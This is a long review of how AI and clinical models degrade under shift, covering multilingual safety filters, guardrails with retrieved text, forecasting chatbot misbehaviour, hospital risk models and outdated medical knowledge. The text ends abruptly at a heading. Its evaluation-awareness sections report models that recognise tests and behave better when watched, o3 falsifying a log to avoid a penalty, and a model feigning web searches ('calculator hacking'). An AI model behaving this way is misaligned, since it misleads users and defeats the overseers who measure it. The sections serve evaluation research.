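A safety filter can learn to use the writing system as a shortcut for judging whether text is unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes filters that raise the "unsafe" score for non-Latin script alone. Its developers built multilingual training data to break that link and tested their filter on translated prompts from an independent source. Those prompts provide a better check than the developers' own held-out data would, although the developers ran the test themselves.

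Safety filters can differ greatly in accuracy on the same language. For *SalamahBench* (2026), human experts judged 1,440 language model answers to Arabic prompts. The filter Qwen3Guard agreed with them on 84.7% of the answers, Llama Guard 4 on 65.3% and PolyGuard on 59.0%. A majority vote of the three reached only 67.8%, because the two weaker filters could outvote the best one. The prompts covered six varieties of Arabic evenly, but only 22 of the answers were in a regional variety, so the results apply almost entirely to standard Arabic.

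The largest models seem much less sensitive to language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), translation into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic did not measurably change the false positive or detection rates of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, used as a filter. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, translation into German, French or Turkish changed about 1% of verdicts, beyond those that would have changed anyway. Smaller filters were more sensitive, but they are cheaper to run on every request.

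Chatbots are sometimes less safe in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied how often chatbots themselves refuse harmful requests, without a separate filter. Of 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 did worse in English than in languages with little training data.

### Long conversations, retrieved documents and specialist subjects

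Some filters score a whole conversation instead of one message. One scoring method in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) raises the risk score as a conversation moves away from its first message. The test used 750 conversations that gradually became harmful and 132 harmless ones. All had three user messages, so length could not be used to tell the two groups apart. The AUROC was 0.083, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because people in harmless conversations change the subject freely, which raised their scores. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful conversations, the method also flagged 97.7% of the harmless ones.

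Added text can also change how a filter classifies a request. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document collection and attaches the results to the user's question. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. On average, the filters changed their classification of 10.9% of the requests, with a range of 3% to 24%. Most changes were from right to wrong, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

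Filters that check answers changed 8.4% of their verdicts when given the same passages. In a manual review of 150 of these changes, 64% were for the worse. Adding just one passage caused most of the disruption, so length is probably not the main cause. Telling the filters about the passages, or having them reason for longer, barely helped. A company can avoid much of the problem by giving the filter only the user's question, but the filter would then miss anything harmful in the documents.

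Filters differ even more on specialist subjects. In one set of legal cases in *Poly-Guard* (2025), some filters flagged none of the harmless examples, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 87.5% of them. The low figures are not evidence of good judgment, because each category holds only a few examples and a filter that never flags anything also has a false positive rate of zero. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a filter trained on additional harmful and technical material from finance, healthcare and law. A bank or hospital would need to measure both false alarms and misses on its own traffic to find out whether such data has helped.

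### Tests built from real conversations

Pre-release tests usually consist of prompts that developers wrote or selected because they are hard. Such prompts can reveal that a model is capable of a serious failure, but they do not show how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI researchers described an alternative in December 2025, in a post on what they called production evaluations, and Williams and colleagues later tested it on a larger scale:

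1. They sample real conversations with the current model, keep each one up to a user's message, and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. A grader, which is another language model, checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of answers with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

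They applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the prompts predicted no change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

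Predicting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. A more demanding test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that were more stable, and developers do not know in advance which categories will be stable.

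The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was the difference between the simulated and real software, not a change in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation of the software. They say they have since fixed one suspected cause.

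The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The comparison uses the same grader before and after release, so the forecast would still look accurate if the grader missed some kind of misbehaviour both times. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface. The simulation can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

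Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. This older public data was a usable but clearly weaker substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data, and were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often.

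### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it infers that its actions will have no consequences.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) revisits measurements from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025. It looks at a stage of training that aimed only to make the model more capable and included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the finished model, such remarks affected how often it misbehaved.

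A model's written reasoning is an incomplete measure of whether it knows it is being tested. In one test, o3 can falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of capability training and release, the share of runs in which it reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares stated awareness in tests and in real traffic, also warns that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it.

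Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the conversations from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions. Rates for the simulated conversations were much closer to those for real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on this and two other measures of test awareness.

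Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to do the same with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. OpenAI's models scored between 0.78 and 0.83, while GPT-5.2's verdicts in the OpenAI study correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. Much of the gap is probably due to the different material. Li and colleagues also found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, so the score depends partly on whose conversations represent real use. Both studies measure what models can detect when asked, which may be more than they detect unprompted.

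### What evaluation awareness adds to distribution shift

Under ordinary distribution shift, a model does badly on some inputs because it learned too little about them. A weather model makes the same forecast whether or not anyone will score it. But a language model with evaluation awareness in effect classifies its inputs as test or real use, and its behaviour can depend on the result.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but in only 0.1% of conversations it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, the measured rate will be 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the real one. The problem may be worse in more capable models, even though the most capable filters coped best with translation.

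*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and suppressing the model's internal awareness of being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tries the third. The researchers trained a model to write code differently when it recognised a test. Adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations made the model behave in tests as it did in use. The researchers could confirm this because they had built in the difference themselves, so the same check is not possible for a behaviour that arose unnoticed.

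More realistic tests are easier to build for ordinary chat than for AI agents, which use tools to run programs and change files. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the responses of an agent's tools, using copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. When another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

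Real conversations rarely contain the situations that worry developers most, such as a chance to sabotage a safety check, so developers have to invent them. Models often treat these invented scenarios as tests. In alignment tests by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in 62–76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

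## Hospital prediction models tested on later patients

Temporal validation means testing a hospital risk model on patients who arrived after its training data ends. Developers can learn a good deal this way because the model calculates the same score whether or not it is being tested, whereas a language model may behave differently when it detects a test. The results are sometimes much worse than on patients from the same years as the training data.

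### Drug-resistant infections in Iași

*Acinetobacter* bacteria are especially dangerous in intensive care because many strains resist most antibiotics. To find a drug that works, a laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample and tests them against a range of antibiotics. The list of results is called an antibiogram. If every tested drug fails, the infection is called pan-resistant.

In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025) tried to predict pan-resistance from the records of 270 *Acinetobacter* infections at a hospital in Iași, Romania. The 65 candidate inputs included the patient's age, the ward, the type of infection and the results for 25 drugs. The researchers developed the model on infections from 2020 to 2023 and kept those from 2024 for a final test.

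For the earlier years, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They split the records into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set.

| | 2020–2023, cross-validation | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 177 | 93 |
| Pan-resistant | 134 (75.7%) | 35 (37.6%) |
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.924 (0.868–0.968) | 0.586 (0.468–0.695) |

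The interval for 2024 includes 0.5, so the model may have done no better than guessing.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent within the paper. The abstract gives 210 and 60 infections, but only 177 and 93 fit the yearly counts and the prevalences. Another table gives AUROCs of 0.620 to 0.671 for three types of model in 2024, all far below the cross-validation result.

### Why the fall in prevalence is not enough

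Luchian and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC partly to the drop in prevalence. But pure label shift, in which only the frequency of each outcome changes, would not have lowered the AUROC, which measures how often the model scores a random infection with the outcome higher than a random infection without it.

The inputs also changed less than label shift would predict. The usual measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input's values into bins and compares the old share of patients in each bin, p, with the new share, q:

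PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

The two factors always have the same sign, so every bin adds to the total, and the index is zero only if no share has changed.

Suppose 90% of pan-resistant infections and 40% of the others have a "resistant" result for a certain drug. At the old prevalence, about 78% of all infections have that result. At the new prevalence, 59% do. With two bins, "resistant" and "not resistant", the index is

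(0.59 − 0.78) ln(0.59 / 0.78) + (0.41 − 0.22) ln(0.41 / 0.22) ≈ 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17

An input that separates the two groups this well should have shifted noticeably when prevalence halved, even if nothing else had changed. In Iași, no drug result had an index above 0.10. The ampicillin/sulbactam result, the input most strongly associated with pan-resistance, is not on the list of the most changed inputs, so its index was at most 0.07. Either the relation between the antibiogram and pan-resistance changed, which would be concept drift, or the model never learned a reliable relation.

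Luchian and colleagues treat an index above 0.20 as substantial, and three inputs exceeded that threshold: two markers for species of *Acinetobacter* (1.92 and 1.62) and age (0.37). Age had no clear association with pan-resistance, so its change probably did little harm. The species markers had much higher values, but the index is unreliable for rare categories. If a category rises from 0.1% of patients to 10%, the index is 0.47. If the category was empty before, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually substitutes a tiny share. If that share is 0.0001%, a rise to 10% gives an index of 1.16. Both species markers were nearly constant across the dataset, so their changes can have affected only a few patients.

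### Overfitting and leakage

The model had very little data for the number of candidate inputs. Luchian and colleagues count 2.1 pan-resistant infections per input and acknowledge that this risks overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Statisticians usually count the rarer outcome, which here was infections that were not pan-resistant. There were only 43 of these, or 0.7 per input.

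The researchers estimated the effect of overfitting with a bootstrap, which repeatedly retrains a model on random resamples of the data and tests it on the records left out. This lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.874, a small part of the total drop. But they ran the bootstrap with a simple logistic regression, which may overfit less than their main model, a neural network. All the resamples also came from the same four years, so the bootstrap could not detect a pattern that held throughout those years and then stopped.

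In the development data, more than 80% of infections were pan-resistant in each year from 2020 to 2022, but only 48% were in 2023. A model whose only input was whether an infection came before 2023 would get an AUROC of about 0.72 on these data, but 0.5 on the 2024 data, because that input would be the same for every infection. Luchian and colleagues did not give their model the year, but other inputs may have revealed it, such as the laboratory's choice of drugs to test. Using such clues would raise a model's score on random folds, but lower it if the model were trained on 2020 to 2022 and tested on 2023. The researchers could have run that second test without touching the 2024 data.

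Leakage between folds may have raised the score further. Bacteria spread from patient to patient on a ward, and two patients infected with the same strain will have similar antibiograms. If one is in the training folds and the other in the test fold, the model can score well by memorizing the strain. The paper does not mention keeping related infections in the same fold.

A more basic problem is that the antibiogram is both an input and the source of the label. A doctor who has its 25 results can see whether any drug worked and doesn't need a prediction. The Epic sepsis model had a milder version of this fault because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A model that had learned the definition of pan-resistance should have worked as well in 2024 as before, so this one must have learned something else.

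An odd result suggests a possible reason for the model's sudden failure. Across the dataset, recorded susceptibility to ampicillin/sulbactam was associated with pan-resistance, which is biologically impossible if the record is right. Luchian and colleagues noticed this and marked the input for an audit. They had also coded every untested drug as "susceptible". Perhaps the laboratory often didn't test this drug on infections that resisted everything else, and the model learned that pattern. If the laboratory's testing habits changed, the model would fail even if the bacteria had not changed. This is a guess, but it fits both the association and the sudden failure.

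Overfitting and patterns specific to the earlier years therefore seem the most likely causes. There may also have been real concept drift, but 93 infections are too few to work out how much each cause contributed.

### An electrocardiogram model and its uncertain dates

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection*, used a much larger dataset of 384,877 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a hospital in Boston. Their model gives separate probabilities for a normal ECG and 12 kinds of heart disease. They reserved the most recent 10% of ECGs and split the rest at random for training and testing. The mean AUROC was 0.845 on the random test set and 0.715 on the reserved ECGs.

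The average hides large differences between diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Random test set | "Most recent" 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.907 | 0.862 |
| Heart failure | 0.887 | 0.845 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.794 | 0.654 |
| Mitral valve disease | 0.771 | 0.578 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.797 | 0.569 |

Mean accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 90.6%, because most of the diagnoses are rare and a model can be accurate just by ruling them out. Their prevalence barely changed, with cardiac arrest, for example, going from 1.9% to 1.8% of recordings.

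Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to changes over time in equipment, patients and labelling. But they split the earlier recordings at random and do not report keeping each patient's recordings in the same split. Hospital patients often have several ECGs, so the model could have learned to recognise a patient from one recording and reused that patient's diagnoses for another. This would help most with conditions that are hard to see in an ECG, and much less with patients who were not in the training data.

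The reserved recordings may not be later ones. The ECGs come from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. According to *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*, which uses the same database, MIMIC-IV protects privacy by shifting all of a patient's dates by a random amount, and gives the true period only as a three-year group. Researchers can compare periods with these groups, as *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology (Detection, Initial Characterization, and Semantic Characterization)* explains. Yang and colleagues do not say how they ordered the recordings. If they sorted them by the shifted dates, the "most recent" tenth consists mostly of patients who happened to get a large shift. The test would then measure how the model does on new patients, and the drop from 0.845 to 0.715 would be evidence of leakage in the random split, not of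 drift.

### A thirst model with good ranking and wrong probabilities

*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (Zhan, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a model built for nurses in a recovery room in Nanjing, China. It uses six facts about the operation, such as its length and the amount of blood lost. The researchers trained it on 650 patients and tested it on 278 others from the same 15 months, then on 152 patients from the next five months.

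The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.881, but the probabilities became unreliable. Analysts commonly check calibration by fitting a line to the predictions after converting them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of the observed risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The intercept was −0.03 and the slope 1.05 on the 278 test patients, but −1.23 and 0.58 on the later patients. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, as is usual, a predicted risk of 90% for the later patients corresponded to a real risk of about 51%, and a predicted 50% to about 23%.

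This mattered because the model flags anyone above 50%. Among later patients without significant thirst, it wrongly flagged 32 of 75 (43%), compared with 19% in the first test. An extra check on a patient who is not thirsty does little harm, but the same error would be serious in a model that triggers surgery or isolation.

Monitoring the inputs alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem. The share of patients with thirst was 55% in the development data and 51% later, and none of the six inputs differed significantly between the periods. With 152 patients, the tests could have missed modest changes. They also looked at each input separately, so they could have missed new combinations of inputs.

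### A steady result for refractive error

In *Prediction of refractive error in adolescents using a multimodal large language model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how short- or long-sighted a young person is from a photograph of the retina and measurements of the eye. The 16,226 records came from 8,113 patients at an eye hospital in Suzhou, China, and ran until January 2025. The researchers never divided a patient's two eyes between the training and test data. On 252 later records, from July to October 2025, the average error was 0.653 dioptres, almost the same as the 0.647 in the original test.

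Another measure, R², fell from 0.883 to 0.654. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct answers, so it can fall when the answers vary less. The reported figures imply that the standard deviation of refractive error was about 2.6 dioptres in the first test and 1.5 in the second. The later group evidently had fewer eyes with extreme refractive errors. The model is least accurate on such eyes, so its average error should have fallen a little. The model may therefore have got slightly worse on comparable patients.

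The result is still good, plausibly because eye length affects focus in the same way every year and the label is a direct measurement, taken after drops that relax the eye's focusing muscles. Neither depends much on a hospital's practices. But the test covers only a few months at the same hospital, so it is weak evidence of how the model will perform after several years.

### Four clinical systems after deployment

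Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each, whereas most temporal validations run a model on stored records. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds during this time. The table compares each system's results before deployment, in its first six months of use, and after that.

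| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

For systems A and B, the AUROC barely changed in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this early problem, as with the thirst model. System D's AUROC, by contrast, fell early, but its calibration held up best.

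Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration and found the strongest association with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. On a standardised scale, the coefficients for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems, while those for patient demographics ranged from −0.03 to −0.06. Late data was also associated with the loss of calibration in three of the four systems. The pattern held when he left out any one system.

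This is useful evidence that a model can deteriorate while its patients stay much the same, but it doesn't prove that missing data caused the deterioration. Each system contributes at most 24 monthly data points, and many things in a hospital rise or fall together over two years. The four systems are anonymous and belong to one organisation, so other researchers can't easily check the results or assume that their own models will decline at the same rate. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, which makes the comparison cleaner but may have removed cases where staff noticed and fixed a problem.

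### Monitoring inputs and outcomes

As soon as the model is running, a hospital can monitor its inputs by counting missing values, measuring how late results arrive, and calculating the PSI for each input. These checks are good at finding broken data feeds. But they cannot detect concept drift if the inputs look the same as before, as with the thirst model, and they can flag a harmless change, such as the change in age in Iași.

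Drift checks also need enough patients. The Iași hospital sees 93 infections a year, or about eight a month. If it compared each month's infections with the 177 from the development period, the two-bin PSI for any given input would average roughly 0.13 even if nothing had changed. It would exceed the 0.20 threshold in about one month in five, and with dozens of inputs there would be a false alarm nearly every month.

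Monitoring outcomes directly checks whether a model's predictions come true, but the outcomes arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay was one to three days for deterioration, up to two weeks for sepsis and up to eight weeks for the outpatient diagnoses. If a model that predicts 30-day outcomes fails on 1 January, the hospital will not have complete results for January's patients until early March. Partial results can mislead before then, because a death on day three is known immediately, while a patient who does well has to be followed for the full 30 days.

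Kopanitsa therefore proposes that missing or late inputs trigger an investigation, after which staff could repair the data feed, change the threshold, recalibrate the model or suspend it. Staff would later use outcomes to confirm whether the problem was real and the response had worked. In the study, the input signals tended to appear before or alongside the loss of calibration, but Kopanitsa did not test whether acting on them would have helped.

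It is sensible for the trigger to start an investigation rather than an automatic update. If a software fault delays blood results by an hour, the best repair is to fix the software. A model retrained on the incomplete data would learn to predict without the blood results, and would make new errors once they arrived on time again.

### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and converts its scores into new probabilities. The simplest version estimates only the intercept and slope from recent patients, so it needs much less data than training a model. It suits a model that still ranks patients well, such as the thirst model, but it cannot repair bad ranking because it keeps patients in the same order.

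In the Iași study, Luchian and colleagues fitted and evaluated their recalibration on the same 2024 patients, which can make recalibration look better than it is. They used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies, so a calibration error close to zero was guaranteed on those patients. The Brier score improved from 0.326 to 0.207, but giving every patient the same risk of 37.6% would have scored 0.235. The claim that the recalibrated model would avoid about 26 unnecessary days of isolation per 100 intensive care admissions also rests on the patients used for fitting.

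Zhan and colleagues did not report results for a recalibrated version of their thirst model, because they had no later patients to test it on.

Retraining can also repair the ranking if there are enough new cases to learn from. Luchian and colleagues added the first 20% of the 2024 infections to the training data, but the AUROC on the rest was 0.584, no better than before. This was a weak test, since it added only about 19 infections to the 177 old ones. They recommend retraining every quarter, but a quarter would bring only about 23 new infections. A hospital this size would probably have to pool its data with others or use a model with far fewer inputs. It would also need to test each new version on later patients, and a regulator may have to approve the change.

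A hospital can also choose a type of model that degrades more slowly. Holzinger and Colletti found that the models that did best on data from their own period degraded fastest, and the Iași results weakly fit that pattern. A combination of two models scored highest in cross-validation, at 0.958, but got 0.620 in 2024. The neural network on its own had the lowest cross-validation score of the three types, 0.926, and the highest in 2024, 0.671. The 2024 test included only 35 pan-resistant infections, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance and is not a reason to prefer neural networks. But a hospital with several years of records can compare candidate models on later years before it picks one.

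### When an alert changes the outcome

Both recalibration and retraining assume that recorded outcomes show whether the predictions were right. This stops being true when staff act on the predictions.

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and the hospital treats everyone above 30%. The treatment prevents half the cases, so 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40. An analyst who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model to match, the next 100 such patients will get a score of 20% and no treatment, and 40 of them will deteriorate. A model retrained on the treated patients' records could make the same mistake by learning that patients with the most alarming signs tend to do well.

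Kopanitsa warns about this problem, and it may have affected his own results. Systems A and B, which lost the most calibration, are also the two that prompt ward staff to act, one through a list of at-risk patients and the other through live alerts. Successful treatment of high-risk patients would lower the calibration slope in this way. But systems A and B also had the strongest association with missing inputs, so the study can't separate the effect of treatment from the effect of missing data.

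The distortion can also run the other way, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests and treatment that complete the definition of sepsis.

Recording who was treated, and when, helps an analyst estimate what would have happened without treatment, but doctors also treat patients for reasons they don't record. The most reliable comparison comes from patients whose scores nobody saw. A hospital can collect such data by running a model silently before it goes live. Once the model is live, the hospital would have to withhold some alerts at random, which is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts save lives.

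## Language models that give out-of-date answers

Keeping a language model current is much harder than recalibrating a hospital's risk model, which can be done with data from a few hundred recent patients. A language model learns facts about almost every subject from trillions of words, and its developer can afford a full training run only occasionally. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If a medical society changes a guideline after that date, the model can give only the old advice unless it receives the new guideline along with the question.

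Many outdated answers concern changes that happened well before the cutoff, though. A likely reason is that the training data contain much more text about the old situation than the new one.

### Why old text outweighs new text

During training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Suppose a football club has changed its manager, and the training data hold eight copies of an article with the old name and two with the new one. If the model gives the old name a probability of p and the new name 1 − p, its average loss is

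−(0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p))

which is smallest at p = 0.8. A chatbot that always picks the likeliest word will then give the old name every time, even though the newer article was in its training data.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found this kind of imbalance in real training data. They use the term effective cutoff for the date of the version of a source that best matches what a model has learned. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the opening of every version. Their measure was perplexity:

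perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (strictly, words and word fragments), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. A lower perplexity means the text was easier to predict. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the dataset's makers had deliberately included three times. RedPajama, a newer open model, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its data were versions from before 2023.

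Most of the old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl from 2023 still picks up pages with text from 2016. Developers used software to remove duplicates, but it missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Another model, FalconRW, was trained without Wikipedia's own site, but it still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. Removing duplicates can also make a model more outdated. When developers did this for the Pile, they deleted the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia, and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

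The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. New York Times articles mostly stay as published, so there are few old versions to outweigh the new ones. For these articles, the models' perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when their web data ended. A model can therefore be up to date on the news but years behind on a page that people keep revising.

Perplexity shows which version of a text a model predicts best, but the model may still give a different answer. Newer studies have tested the answers themselves. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that accuracy on current medical guidelines was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest this is because older guidelines have had more time to collect citations. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) support this in *Facts Fade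 Fast*. They searched the training data of an open model, OLMo 2, for thousands of reviews of medical evidence by Cochrane, which updates its reviews as new trials appear, and found that the titles of newer reviews occurred less often.

### Superseded medical guidance

Guan and colleagues built their test from 721 differences between an older and a newer version of the same guideline. Each question has five options: the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible recommendations that match neither version, and "I don't know". They asked 14 models every question with the options in three different orders. The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column leaves out invalid answers and "I don't know".

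| | Current | Superseded | Other wrong | "I don't know" | Superseded, as share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 82% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 60% |

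One of the three wrong recommendations is superseded advice, so a model that picked among them at random would choose it 33% of the time. Every model in the table chose it far more often. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but most of those mistakes were advice that had once been correct, and a patient or a busy doctor may find it hard to recognise such advice as wrong.

These rates may understate how often errors occur in ordinary use, because the questions give the year of the guideline and few patients would do that. But language models extracted the differences, checked them and wrote the questions, so some of the errors counted may be faults in the test.

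When Guan and colleagues asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were for the current one. For guidelines with exactly two versions, they also asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether each recommendation was in force. A model that had learned the dates would switch from the old advice to the new in the right year. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the three smaller models never did. Models evidently learn many recommendations without reliably learning when they applied.

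Vladika and colleagues asked eight models 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its conclusion, such as whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The models gave the outdated answer 32.0% to 40.6% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because there were only three possible answers (supported, refuted and not enough information), so guessing would also produce the outdated one about a third of the time. On the full set of 16,501 questions, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year, which is better evidence of a problem with recent knowledge. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain most of that decline.

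*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another benchmark, which pairs 195 current recommendations with outdated versions that its developers made up. The benchmark can test whether a model rejects bad advice, but not whether the model repeats advice that was once standard.

Direct evidence on how language models handle changed drug warnings is hard to find, but there is reason to expect errors. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that language models reproduce this imbalance, which is absent from official drug labels. The imbalance is unrelated to the age of the information, so a newly added warning would be at a disadvantage both because it is a warning and because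 it is new.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, many copies stay on the web, and only a short notice records that the paper is no longer valid. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. The models were given each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. They answered "no" for 82% to 88% of the papers.

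The models identified 12% to 18% of retractions and wrongly labelled a sound paper as retracted in only about 0.1% of usable answers, so their correct identifications reflect something learned in training rather than random guesses. But their explanations of those retractions were usually partly or wholly wrong. When they answered "no", the reason they gave was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had only searched that text.

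*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's low number is not necessarily a sign of caution, because a model can't rely on a paper it hasn't identified, and ChatGPT was also the best of the three at working out which paper a question referred to.

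### Vulnerable software versions

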